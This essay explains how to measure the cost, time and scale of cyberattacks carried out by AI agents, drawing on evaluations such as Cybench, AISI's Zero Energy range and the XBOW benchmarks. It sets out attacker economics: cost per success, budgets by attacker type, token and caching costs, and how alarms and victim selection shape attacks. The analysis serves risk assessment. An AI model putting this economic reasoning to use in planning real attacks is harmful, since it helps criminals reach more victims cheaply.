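# Measuring the cost, speed and scale of AI cyberattacks

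## Why a success rate does not show what an attack costs

An AI cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which an AI model does some or all of the work that a human attacker would otherwise do. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers test models for this ability by giving them attack tasks in closed environments. They usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. This rate gives some idea of what a model can do, but it does not measure how much an attempt costs, how long it takes or how many victims an attacker could reach for the same money. All three affect whether an attack that works in a test is worth carrying out in the real world.

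### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system, usually a mistake in its software, that could let someone do what the owner forbids. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not know about, so it has no patch (an update that fixes it). A known flaw, or n-day, is already public, but some systems still have it because their owners have not installed the patch. The difference affects cost because an attacker must first find or buy a zero-day, while a known flaw has at least a public description.

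An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by running commands and using tools in a loop, reading the output of each command before choosing the next. Models read and write text in tokens, which are typically a few characters long, and providers charge by the token. An attempt is one run of an agent at one task, and it ends in success, in failure or at a spending limit. Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, evaluators repeat the task and report how many attempts succeed. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an essay by Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests for AI models, uses the example of 22 successes in 100 attempts.

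The tasks come in two main forms. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle, borrowed from human competitions, in which the agent must defeat some protection to find a hidden string of text, the flag. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) uses Cybench, a public collection of 39 such puzzles from four competitions, in subjects such as cryptography and web applications. A cyber range is a larger task, in which the agent must carry out a whole attack in sequence on a simulated computer network, starting from its first foothold. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, has experts build its ranges. Its earlier ranges had no defenders. Its newest, Zero Energy, is a company network with no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

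A success rate does not always reflect a model's ability, either. In the Cybench tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. Kassianik and colleagues rightly attribute that score to a safety filter and draw no conclusion from it about the model's ability.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents attack copies of the same test server, and each succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. They would rank equally in a table of success rates, even if an attempt costs $2 and takes an hour with Agent A but costs $200 and takes a week with Agent B.

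An attacker with $2,000 can pay for 1,000 attempts with agent A and expect about 200 successes. The same money buys ten attempts with agent B and about two successes. If the owner of a real server with the same flaw will install a patch in three days, agent A can make 72 attempts in a row before then, but agent B cannot finish its first. Running many copies of agent B at once would not help, because each copy still needs a week. If 1,000 servers belonging to different companies have the flaw, one attempt at each costs $2,000 in total with agent A and $200,000 with agent B, and many criminals could afford only the smaller sum.

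The two agents differ in cost, time and the number of targets they let an attacker reach, and each of these needs its own measurement. Cost has to include failed attempts, so evaluators increasingly report an expected cost per success, which is the total cost divided by the number of successes. Time means clock time from a stated starting point to a stated level of access. The number of targets depends on how much of the cost an attacker pays once and how much they pay again for each new victim.

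Real results show the same pattern, though less starkly. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of the puzzles, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% under a tighter spending cap. All the attempts together cost $94.58 with Claude and $30.43 with DeepSeek. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results on a harder test, in which both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Both Astra models therefore have a success rate of 100%, but they differ in speed and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 over 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 over 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five-hour run in the headline cost about $50, so cost varied more than threefold even between runs of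 the same model. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers should not expect the same results.

### The attacker's expense as a measure of security

The idea of judging a system by what it would cost to defeat is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial for engineers, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. They added two more from the analysis of physical security, but warned that these applied only imperfectly to computers. One of the two is to compare the cost of getting round a protection, called its work factor, with the resources of a likely attacker.

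Their example is a password of four letters. With 26 letters to choose from, there are

$$26^4 = 456{,}976$$

possible passwords. Someone typing guesses at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, would need about 53 days without a break to try them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that one might think such a password adequate. A large computer that could test a million passwords a second would get through the list in under half a second. The password is identical in both cases, and its adequacy depends entirely on who is attacking and with what equipment.

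This calculation works for passwords because the attacker knows how long the list is and every guess takes the same effort. Neither is true of ordinary software. If a program correctly checks a user's permissions before it opens a file, no amount of systematic trying will get past the check. An attacker can only wait for an accidental hardware failure or search for a programming mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take. Nobody knows in advance how many mistakes a program contains or whether another hour of searching will find one. The experiment is also hard to repeat with people, because someone who has found a flaw once knows where it is.

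Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, argued that companies had little reason to pay for security because customers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one. Schechter proposed using a market to measure each product's "cost to break" and publishing the result. This was defined as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of discovering and exploiting a vulnerability in the product. Cryptographers already estimated similar costs for their codes by pricing the cheapest tools and the best known methods.

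For other software, Schechter suggested offering rewards. If a company offers, say, $5,000 for a working exploit against a product and somebody sells it one, a criminal could presumably have bought the same exploit for that price, so the cost to break the product is at most $5,000. To find a minimum, a developer offers $5,000 for every flaw in its own product and repairs each one reported. Once the reports stop, the developer can claim that breaking the product costs at least $5,000. The method doesn't require knowing how large the search is, but it assumes that the people able to find flaws hear about the offer and think it worth their time. The maximum also stops applying once the product's maker repairs the flaw that the exploit uses.

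Schechter also noted, in a footnote, that a system costing $1,000 to break is not strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who can spread that cost over ten or more thefts. The following year, Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003) considered this problem for packaged software that many organisations install, where thieves can use a single vulnerability against many of them. An exploit that costs $1,000 to develop costs $2 per victim if it works against 500 companies, not counting what each extra attack costs to carry out.

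Estimating the cost of an attack is an old problem, and AI agents make part of it easier. An evaluator can run the same agent from the same starting point a hundred times, with no memory shared between runs, and calculate the cost of each attempt from the tokens used. A different agent or a skilled person might do the job for less, so the result is at best an upper limit on the cost to break a system, and only for systems that resemble the one tested.

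Defenders have taken up the same reasoning. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes to judge decoys, the fake systems that defenders plant to mislead intruders, by an exchange rate, which is the resources that attackers waste on the decoy, weighted by attacker, divided by all the resources the defender uses to run it. The result depends a good deal on how one converts the units, because the attacker's side of the ratio mixes hours and numbers of commands, while the defender's mixes tokens, electricity and staff time.

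### The case for economic measures in AI evaluations

Tests of AI models developed largely apart from this tradition. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object that many studies presented a completed task as direct evidence of danger. They point out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard, and a test score supplies part of the estimate of frequency. The rest of that estimate depends on whether attackers would adopt the tool. The paper's list of influences on adoption includes a large reduction in the cost of an existing operation, the ability to attack many victims at once, ease of use and the chance of evading defences.

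Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as their main example. Language models could write convincing phishing messages by late 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the message was probably not what limited phishing operations, though they acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The inference seems reasonable. Making one step nearly free does little to lower the cost of an attack if most of the expense lies in another step, so a useful cost estimate has to cover the whole operation.

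Lukošiūtė and Swanda also put 100 technical questions of the kind an intruder might ask to three chat models of the time. The models answered at least 90% of them. Two were right a little over half the time, and the third about a third of the time. Despite these scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because a chat assistant neither cut an attacker's costs greatly nor let the attacker work on a much larger scale. The rating dates from early 2025 and covers models that answered questions, so it should not be applied to agents that can break into a hardened network unaided. New systems can still be assessed the same way, by estimating how far they lower an attacker's costs.

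They therefore recommend that evaluators include economic measures alongside scores, and they cite two precedents. An analysis of automated phishing found that it requires a fairly large initial outlay but is likely to be profitable in many scenarios, especially for attackers who target many people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2024 that AI did certain tasks for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. In one case, an agent fixed a software library for under $2, a job that took a skilled person more than two hours. METR's comparison covers only tasks that both AI and humans could complete, so it does not show that AI would cut the cost of hacking in general by the same proportion.

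Lukošiūtė and Swanda take seriously the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become threatening, so broad capability testing serves as an early warning. They reply that researchers with limited time must set priorities somehow. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an evaluator who is already running a test can record what it costs and how long it takes with little extra effort.

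Some evaluations now report cost, but many do not. After the release of GPT-5.2, Irregular still found cost "largely missing" from published evaluations. It named two exceptions. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average cost per trial on one benchmark, and an update to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave an average cost per success. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* noted that most evaluations of agents still gave a single number without showing how much the agent could spend. AISI now tests models at several budgets. The Cybench study by Kassianik and colleagues, from the same month, reports success under fixed cost caps and the dollars spent per solved puzzle. The Zero Energy results include a median cost and a median time for each model that succeeded.

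These bills are for model usage. The Cybench study counts the agent's command line as free and leaves the cost of the computers that ran the tests out of its totals. A real intruder would also have to pay for servers and for the time of whoever directs the agent.

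## Choosing which attackers the measurement is for

A low price per attempt helps some attackers far more than others. A criminal who will take money from any company with a certain security flaw can try one company after another until the budget runs out. An intelligence agency that wants one ministry's files may have plenty of money, but its first failed attempt could alert the ministry's security staff. Irregular separates these cases. The criminal accepts a low success rate and relies on scale, so the expected cost per success is a good guide to the danger. For the agency, a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

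The criminal is cost-limited, because the attack ends when the money runs out, while the agency is detection-limited, because the attack ends when someone notices it. An evaluator should decide which attacker a test is meant to represent before choosing what to measure, since the same result can be alarming if the attacker is cost-limited and reassuring if the attacker is detection-limited. In one of Irregular's tests, a model solved a challenge about misused cryptography in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 per attempt, or $224 per success. Most criminals can afford that, but an attacker who gets only one attempt would fail 98.3% of the time, however much money they had.

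For a detection-limited attacker, the useful figure is the chance of at least one success in the number of attempts the target allows. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the target allows $k$ attempts, that chance is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

At Irregular's 1.7% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 16% in ten attempts and 82% in a hundred. These figures assume that attempts are independent. If attempts tend to fail for the same reason, such as a defence the agent never gets past, extra attempts raise the chance by less.

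### When cost is the main barrier

Irregular gives four conditions that make cost the main barrier: the attacker has many possible targets, can try repeatedly, faces few consequences for failing, and is up against defenders who struggle to tell real attacks from failed ones and ordinary traffic. It notes that a real case may combine only some of these.

Having many targets helps only if the attacker can tell which are worth attacking. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley calls a target viable if the attack would work on it and bring in more than an average attack costs. If a fraction $d$ of targets is viable, and the attacker needs a fraction $T$ of attacks to pay off, the attacker must find a visible feature that is at least $T/d$ times as common among viable targets as among the rest. With one viable target in 10,000 and a need for one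 success in 20 attacks, the feature must be at least 500 times as common. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that mammograms are positive about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it. An attacker with a million possible targets may therefore have no affordable way to find the hundred viable ones.

Repeated attempts become impossible if the target locks the intruder out after one alarm. Suppose a failed attempt sets off the alarm with probability $q$, and the attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the alarm sounds. The chance of getting in is then

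$$S = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If one failed attempt in ten sets off the alarm, Irregular's 1.7% success rate per attempt gives the attacker a 15% chance of eventually getting in. The attacker makes fewer than nine attempts on average and spends about $33. A $1 million budget would not improve those odds, because the alarm ends the attack long before the money runs out. To assess this kind of attack, an evaluator has to measure how often failures raise an alarm, which is impossible in a test range without alarms.

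The same lockout makes little difference to an attacker who can choose from a thousand similar companies. Each company costs the attacker about $33 and offers a 15% chance of success, so a success still costs $224. The alarms only make the attacker go through more companies, about seven per success, or 59 if every failure sounds the alarm. A large supply of targets can therefore make up for having few attempts at each, provided that switching targets costs nothing and the companies do not warn one another.

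Failure can hurt even a criminal who doesn't fear arrest. Irregular's examples are mostly about states, for which a failed operation can bring legal or political trouble, but it also notes that a failure may permanently close the path the attacker was using. If a failed attempt reveals a zero-day, the software's maker can patch the flaw, and the attacker then gradually loses the use of it against every target.

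The claim that noise swamps defenders is the weakest of the four. Herley argues nearly the opposite, that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss and alerts both defenders and rival criminals. Ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them, also provides some evidence against the claim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites the security company Secureworks, which found that the average time ransomware attackers spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks thought this was probably because attackers wanted to lower their chance of detection. If so, even criminals who choose their victims opportunistically are partly limited by detection, and a cost measured without defenders will tend to be too low for them.

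### Attacks that scale and attacks that take effort for each target

Before AI agents, the main reason that most people escaped careful, tailored attacks was probably the work involved. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, set out to explain why so few internet users seemed to come to harm when so many neglected basic precautions. The explanation rests on how an attacker's costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as mass spam, the total cost $C$ hardly depends on the number of people attacked, $N$. In a non-scalable attack, the attacker has to put in effort for each person, so doubling the number of people doubles the cost:

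$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N) \quad \text{(scalable)} \qquad\qquad C(2N) = 2\,C(N) \quad \text{(non-scalable)}$$

One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, an attacker with the same budget who spent an hour on each victim, valued at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people. The spammer reaches roughly 900,000 people for each person the careful attacker reaches.

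Better results per victim do not close a gap of that size. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. For a spammer to gain from that improvement, personalising each message would have to cost less than $0.00002, which in 2010 ruled out any human involvement. In a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley said the spammer's best policy is to "attack everyone as often as possible". A careful attacker has to look for people with far more to lose than average, which works only if a few people hold most of the wealth and the attacker can tell who they are. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so a careful attacker ignores nearly everyone.

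Agents weaken the assumption that effort for each target means human effort. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that for over a decade, defenders have relied on attackers being unable to afford tailored attacks at scale. They expect agents to end this by probing thousands of targets "at almost no additional cost". This is a position paper, and "almost no additional cost" is too strong for harder targets. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 to break into AISI's Zero Energy network, breaking into a thousand such networks would cost $168,000. Such an attack is still non-scalable by Herley's definition, because each new target adds the same amount to the total cost. Agents have made the effort for each target much cheaper, and attackers can now buy it without hiring anyone.

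Cheaper attacks also make it easier to find viable targets, even if the agent is no better than a person at recognising them. If each attack becomes a hundred times cheaper and a success is worth the same as before, an attacker who needed one success in 20 attacks needs only one in 2,000. If one target in 10,000 is viable, the visible feature used to choose victims then has to be only five times as common among viable targets as among all targets, instead of 500 times. Many features that were useless for choosing victims would become good enough. The change is most dangerous for small organisations that attackers used to ignore because they couldn't tell which ones would pay.

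It is less clear whether agents weaken Herley's view that mass attacks are easy to notice. That view applies to attacks that look alike, and Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods and adjust when they meet a defence. This is plausible, but they do not measure how often defenders notice. Agents probably help attackers least with turning access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need intermediaries to pass the money on before the bank acts. Herley thought that recruiting these intermediaries was the bottleneck in password theft. Zhuo and colleagues reply that an agent could search each victim's files for whatever is most valuable. That might bring in more money from some victims, but banks could still reverse most fraudulent transfers.

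### What real attackers can spend

To judge whether attackers can afford an attack, an evaluator needs an estimate of their resources. The most common scale comes from RAND, an American research organisation, whose 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft divided operations into five levels of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The lowest level is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable individual with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third, which covers well-known criminal groups, is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The top two levels are state operations. A standard one has 100 people and $10 million, and one for the state's highest priorities has 1,000 people and $1 billion.

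These are budgets for one operation, so they cannot be used directly as budgets for one victim. The levels also describe operations rather than groups, so a skilled group counts as one of the lower levels when it attacks at random. The definitions list people and money separately, so it is unclear whether the money has to cover wages. RAND warns that estimating the price of an attack can mislead when the attacker is a state. Developing an exploit for a web browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one pays much less to use it again. A dollar budget is therefore more informative for the lower levels, where attackers have less to reuse.

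Murray and colleagues adopt the RAND levels and add detail on criminal groups. Their most complete example is a ransomware group of about ten people with about $1 million, which attacks small and medium-sized companies using software rented from a larger gang. They cite a 2021 estimate that such groups spend at least $100,000 a month, but call it questionable because its source did not specify how many people or what kind of group it covered. Their other figures add up to less than $35,000 a month, excluding any exploits the group buys. Of this, $25,000 pays ten people $30,000 a year each, their assumed salary for a Russian expert, and the rest covers tools and servers. At their best estimate of 200 attempts a year, the group would spend roughly $2,000 per attempt based on these figures, or roughly $6,000 based on the 2021 estimate.

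Murray and colleagues conclude that this group's attacks are limited by skilled hours, not by cost. The larger gang takes its fee as a share of the ransom, about 20%, and the remaining expenses are mostly fixed. There are also enough victims, since about 10% of devices may still lack a patch four months after its release. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. An average attempt therefore takes 4.25 days of one person's work, which they round up to five. With six of the ten people working on attacks, the group could make six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues halve that to allow for delays and poor coordination, which gives about 150 attempts a year.

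Murray and colleagues' check against past attacks gives a much higher number, 350 attempts a year, but it looks unsound. It starts from three or four successful attacks per person per year, assumes that one attempt in ten succeeds, and multiplies by ten people. But most of the records behind it count successes per affiliate, meaning a customer of the larger gang, and elsewhere they treat the whole ten-person group as one affiliate. Without multiplying by ten people, the records suggest about 35 attempts a year. The final estimate of 200, with a range from 75 to 500, rests mainly on the calculation from working hours, which depends on assumptions about how long each step takes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers also apply to a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.

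Even so, the example shows that staff time, rather than money, can limit how much a group attacks. The slow parts of the work are choosing victims, moving through the network, finding the backups and negotiating, and an agent could take over at least some of them. If an attempt cost a few hundred dollars, the group could afford the agent within its current spending and make far more attempts than six people have time for. Its spending would then start to depend on how much it attacks, and money would become the limit. Until then, the most informative figure for such a group is how many hours of skilled human work each attempt still needs.

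Cost estimates for amateur attackers need a different adjustment. Irregular points out that an unsophisticated attacker who cannot reproduce the evaluator's setup faces higher costs than the test measured, so these estimates should come from testing an agent that anyone could obtain and run.

| Attacker | What limits it | Measure to report first |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Money and skill | Expected cost per success with a readily available agent |
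| Lone professional with about $10,000, attacking many targets | Money | Expected cost per success |
| Ransomware group of about ten people | Skilled working hours | Hours of human work per attempt |
| Criminal group with one guarded target | Detection | Chance of success within the attempts the target allows |
| State agency with one guarded target | Detection and the consequences of exposure | Chance of success on the first attempt without raising an alarm |

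## Adding up the cost of one attempt

For attackers limited by money, every estimate starts with the cost of a single attempt. Part of that cost is fixed, so the attacker pays it only once, however many targets they attack. The rest is marginal, so the attacker pays it again with each attempt.

| Item | Fixed or marginal | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | Marginal | Tokens the model reads at full price |
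| Cached input tokens | Marginal | Tokens it reads again at a discount, and any charge for storing them |
| Output tokens | Marginal | Tokens it writes, including its reasoning |
| Paid tools | Marginal, unless the tool has a flat fee | Number of calls and price per call |
| Servers | Mostly marginal | Hours of use and hourly rent |
| Building the agent | Fixed | Staff hours and model usage during development |
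| Human supervision | Marginal | Minutes per attempt and hourly wage |
| Checking the result | Marginal | Model usage and staff time per claimed success |

### From token counts to dollars

An agent sends the model a new request at every turn. Each request normally repeats everything so far: the instructions, the descriptions of the tools, and every earlier command with its output. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up $b$ tokens and each turn adds $a$ more, the total input over $n$ turns is

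$$T_{\text{input}} = nb + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With $b$ = 10,000 and $a$ = 1,000, the model reads 550,000 tokens in 25 turns and 1,725,000 in 50, so doubling the number of turns more than triples the input. In very long attempts, the input grows more slowly if the agent shortens its history. The agents that Kassianik and colleagues tested did this whenever they had filled 90% of their context window.

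Prompt caching makes the repetition cheaper. The provider keeps its processing of the start of a request and charges a lower price when the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. The model bill for an attempt is then

$$c = p_{\text{new}}T_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{cached}}T_{\text{cached}} + p_{\text{output}}T_{\text{output}}$$

where each $T$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is a price per token.

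*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) contains all the numbers this formula needs. David and Gervais ran their agent, MAPTA, on OpenAI's GPT-5 against the 104 XBOW benchmarks, small web applications that each contain a deliberate flaw and a hidden flag. The last column below reprices MAPTA's cached tokens as ordinary input.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
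|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 3,244,880 | $1.25 | $4.06 | $4.06 |
| Cached input | 50,524,032 | $0.125 | $6.32 | $63.16 |
| Output | 1,100,790 | $10.00 | $11.01 | $11.01 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | $21.38 | $78.22 |

An average attempt cost about $0.21 and would have cost $0.75 without caching. Output was the largest item, at half the cost, but would have been only 14% without caching. David and Gervais also list 594,880 reasoning tokens, but the total for all attempts matches theirs only if the output count already includes those tokens. Charging for them separately would add $5.95 to that total.

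The 73% saving is in line with other measurements. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Break the Cache* that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model, for agents that searched the web to answer research questions.

This saving is easy to lose without noticing. Because the match has to begin at the first token, an agent that puts the exact time at the top of its instructions is charged full price at every turn. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular agent programs, and 108 produced no error message. One raised costs by roughly 75%. In 23 of the 120, caching worked but the program miscounted or misreported the tokens. An evaluator should therefore check the total against the provider's invoice and publish the share of input that was cached.

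Some providers also charge for storage. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge for storing text for five minutes that is 25% higher than the price of ordinary input, and reading the text back costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most models. Text that the model reads twice therefore costs 1.35 times the price of one ordinary reading, rather than 2 times. But if an agent waits 20 minutes for a scan to finish, the storage charge may apply again.

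### Why input dominated the Mako bill

Mako is a web-attack agent built by the company LaunchSafe. Narisetty and Kore (2026) report in *Mako* that by July 2026 the agent had solved all 104 XBOW benchmarks for $478.99, or $4.61 per benchmark. The campaign used about 1.03 billion tokens, roughly 95% of them input. At every turn, the agent sent the model descriptions of about 180 tools along with its growing memory, and the model wrote back only about 100 tokens.

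Output tokens cost more than input tokens, but Mako produced too few of them to add much to the bill. It ran mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Narisetty and Kore estimate that this model read about 920 million tokens and wrote about 8 million, which comes to $276 for input and $20 for output. Mako switched to a more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after using 70% of its turns without confirming a flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled about 8% of the tokens but accounted for 36% of the bill.

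The dollar total is more reliable than the token counts. Narisetty and Kore calculated the counts from the bill and Google's list prices, so multiplying them by those prices doesn't independently check them. The model processed more than a billion input tokens if Google billed some of them at its cached price, which is a tenth of the normal price.

The $4.61 is an average over the whole campaign, and it probably includes a good deal of development. Narisetty and Kore nonetheless conclude from it that the marginal cost of turning a web address into a working exploit is negligible. The successful runs they list took 10.5 turns on average, or about 1,100 in all. If those runs alone had used a billion input tokens, the model would have processed more than 900,000 tokens per turn, close to the most it can take in at once. The bill must cover many other runs, presumably failed attempts and tests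 of the roughly 50 tools that LaunchSafe built or improved during the campaign.

For an attacker, most of that would be a fixed cost. Someone who already had the finished agent would probably pay much less than $4.61 to attack another site of the same kind. Starting from nothing would cost more, because the total covers only model usage, not the engineers' wages.

### Tools, servers and people

Paid tools can cost more than the model. Kassianik and colleagues count half a cent for a web search but $1.29 for a purchased record of a domain name's past owners, about six times the cost of an average MAPTA attempt. They saved and reused the results of these lookups during testing but still counted every lookup at full price, which is good practice because an attacker wouldn't have the saved results. These charges applied only to the defensive half of their study, in which agents investigated past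 intrusions.

Ordinary servers add little to the cost of an attempt. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to host a running agent, so hosting MAPTA's average attempt of 275 seconds would cost less than a cent. Hosting that hides the attacker's identity would presumably cost more.

Human time can easily cost more than everything else. Murray and colleagues assume a Russian expert earns $30,000 a year, or about $15 an hour. At that rate, ten minutes of supervision costs $2.50, which is twelve times the model bill for an average MAPTA attempt but very little compared with the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into the Zero Energy network.

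Checking whether an attack worked costs almost nothing on the XBOW benchmarks, because a correct flag proves it. Real targets have no flag, so when David and Gervais ran MAPTA on ten real open-source applications, they added a separate agent to test each exploit. The average cost rose to $3.67 per application, though much of the increase probably came from the larger programs and their source code, which MAPTA could read in these tests. The figure leaves out any time people spend checking the reported flaws.

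Building an agent may cost an attacker nothing, since David and Gervais published MAPTA's code. They also repaired 43 of the 104 benchmarks because those 43 relied on outdated software. An estimate of the attacker's costs should exclude that work, since it was part of the evaluation.

### Which price to use

The provider's list price is the best basis for the main cost figure, because anyone can look it up and repeat the calculation. That figure should exclude temporary promotions, which Anthropic keeps separate from list prices in its rate card. The evaluator also needs to name the service level. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs twice as much in a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast.

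An open-weight model has no single list price, because many companies host the same model. Kassianik and colleagues averaged the prices of three hosts. An attacker could instead rent hardware and run the model privately, and the price per token would then depend on how much of the time the hardware is in use. If a server costs $20 an hour and can process 10,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.56 when the server is always in use, and $5.56 when the attacker only has enough work to use it a tenth of the time.

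Subscriptions can be far cheaper than paying list prices for tokens. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Willison estimated that 30 days of coding on two $100 subscriptions used tokens worth $2,180 at list prices. In a more systematic test, described in Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and used each up to its weekly limit. According to Tech Jack Solutions, SemiAnalysis got tokens worth up to $14,000 a month from a $200 ChatGPT plan and up to $8,000 from a $200 Claude plan.

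At best, a subscriber pays a seventieth of the list price. But each plan has a usage limit, and the provider can close the account. Even $14,000 of usage would cover only about 83 attempts at $168 each, so an attacker with a thousand targets would need a dozen accounts. The discount is useful for a low estimate of what a small attacker might pay, but the main estimate should still use the list price.

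When an attacker uses a stolen login or key, the account's owner pays for the tokens, and the attacker pays only what it cost to get it. Stolen access has no reliable price, and it ends when the owner notices. An evaluator can do little more than publish the token counts and say that the attacker's cost might be close to zero.

### Why dollars need token counts, a model version and a date

A dollar figure soon goes out of date. At the prices of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the tokens that MAPTA used would have cost $138. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 kept the same basic prices in September but cut the price of cached input by 75%. That brings the total down to $100. With the lower prices listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it falls to $80. These totals exclude storage charges, and a Claude model would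 not have used exactly as many tokens as GPT-5 did. A reader can quickly update the cost from the three token counts, but not from a dollar total alone.

Token counts can also be a poor guide to cost. *AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) tested an agent with specialised tools on the same 104 benchmarks. The agent used 98% fewer tokens than MAPTA but cost only 64% less, at $7.73. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which costs more per token than MAPTA's model, GPT-5, and most of MAPTA's tokens were cached, which made them cheaper.

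The amount of text in a token also varies between models. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, the price per token stayed the same, but the new model divided the same text into up to 35% more tokens. A cost figure therefore needs to specify the exact model version.

### What the totals omit, and how to allow for it

Kassianik and colleagues state what their totals exclude, which makes them easier to interpret than most. They leave out the test machines, the agents' command line, the infrastructure for Splunk (a program for searching security logs), storage, and the time analysts would spend reviewing the results. An attacker doesn't need the defenders' log-searching system, and storage is probably cheap. Review time matters more to an attacker's costs, because someone may have to decide whether an attack worked and what to do next.

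A criminal's costs could differ from any such total. A criminal also needs staff and servers, which raise the bill, but may have better tools, which lower it. AWE shows how much tools can save. One of the Mako benchmarks went from a failure after 18 turns to a success in two when LaunchSafe improved a tool's description and the way the tool found its targets, without adding any new attack method.

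The evaluator can deal with this by publishing a range around the measured figure and explaining each end. For an attempt at an XBOW benchmark, the measured figure is MAPTA's $0.21. The low end could be AWE's average of $0.07, although AWE solved only 54 of the benchmarks and MAPTA solved 80, so this end applies mainly to the flaws AWE specialises in. For the high end, the evaluator could assume that caching fails and a person spends ten minutes on each attempt, which gives about $3.26 including hosting. The evaluator should report fixed costs separately, because the fixed cost per attempt depends on how many attempts the attacker makes.

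The high end of the range is more than 40 times the low end, but the range is still useful for some questions. An amateur with $1,000 could afford about 300 attempts even at $3.26 each, so money would not stop them from attacking sites like these. The range is less useful for judging how much cheaper one agent is than another. If two agents use $0.20 and $0.40 of tokens per attempt, the second costs twice as much in tokens. But if each attempt also needs $2.50 of human work, the second costs only 7% more in total.

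## Calculating the expected cost of a success

An attacker who is limited by money cares less about the price of one attempt than about how much a success will cost. Suppose an attempt costs $c$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, and no attempt affects the next. The attacker pays for one attempt and, with probability $1-p$, is back at the start. The expected cost $E$ of reaching a success is therefore

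$$E = c + (1-p)E, \quad \text{so} \quad E = \frac{c}{p}$$

An agent that succeeds once in 50 attempts at $2 each has an expected cost per success of $100. Evaluators do not know the probability of success, $p$, exactly, but they can estimate $c/p$, where $c$ is the cost per attempt, by dividing the total cost by the number of successes.

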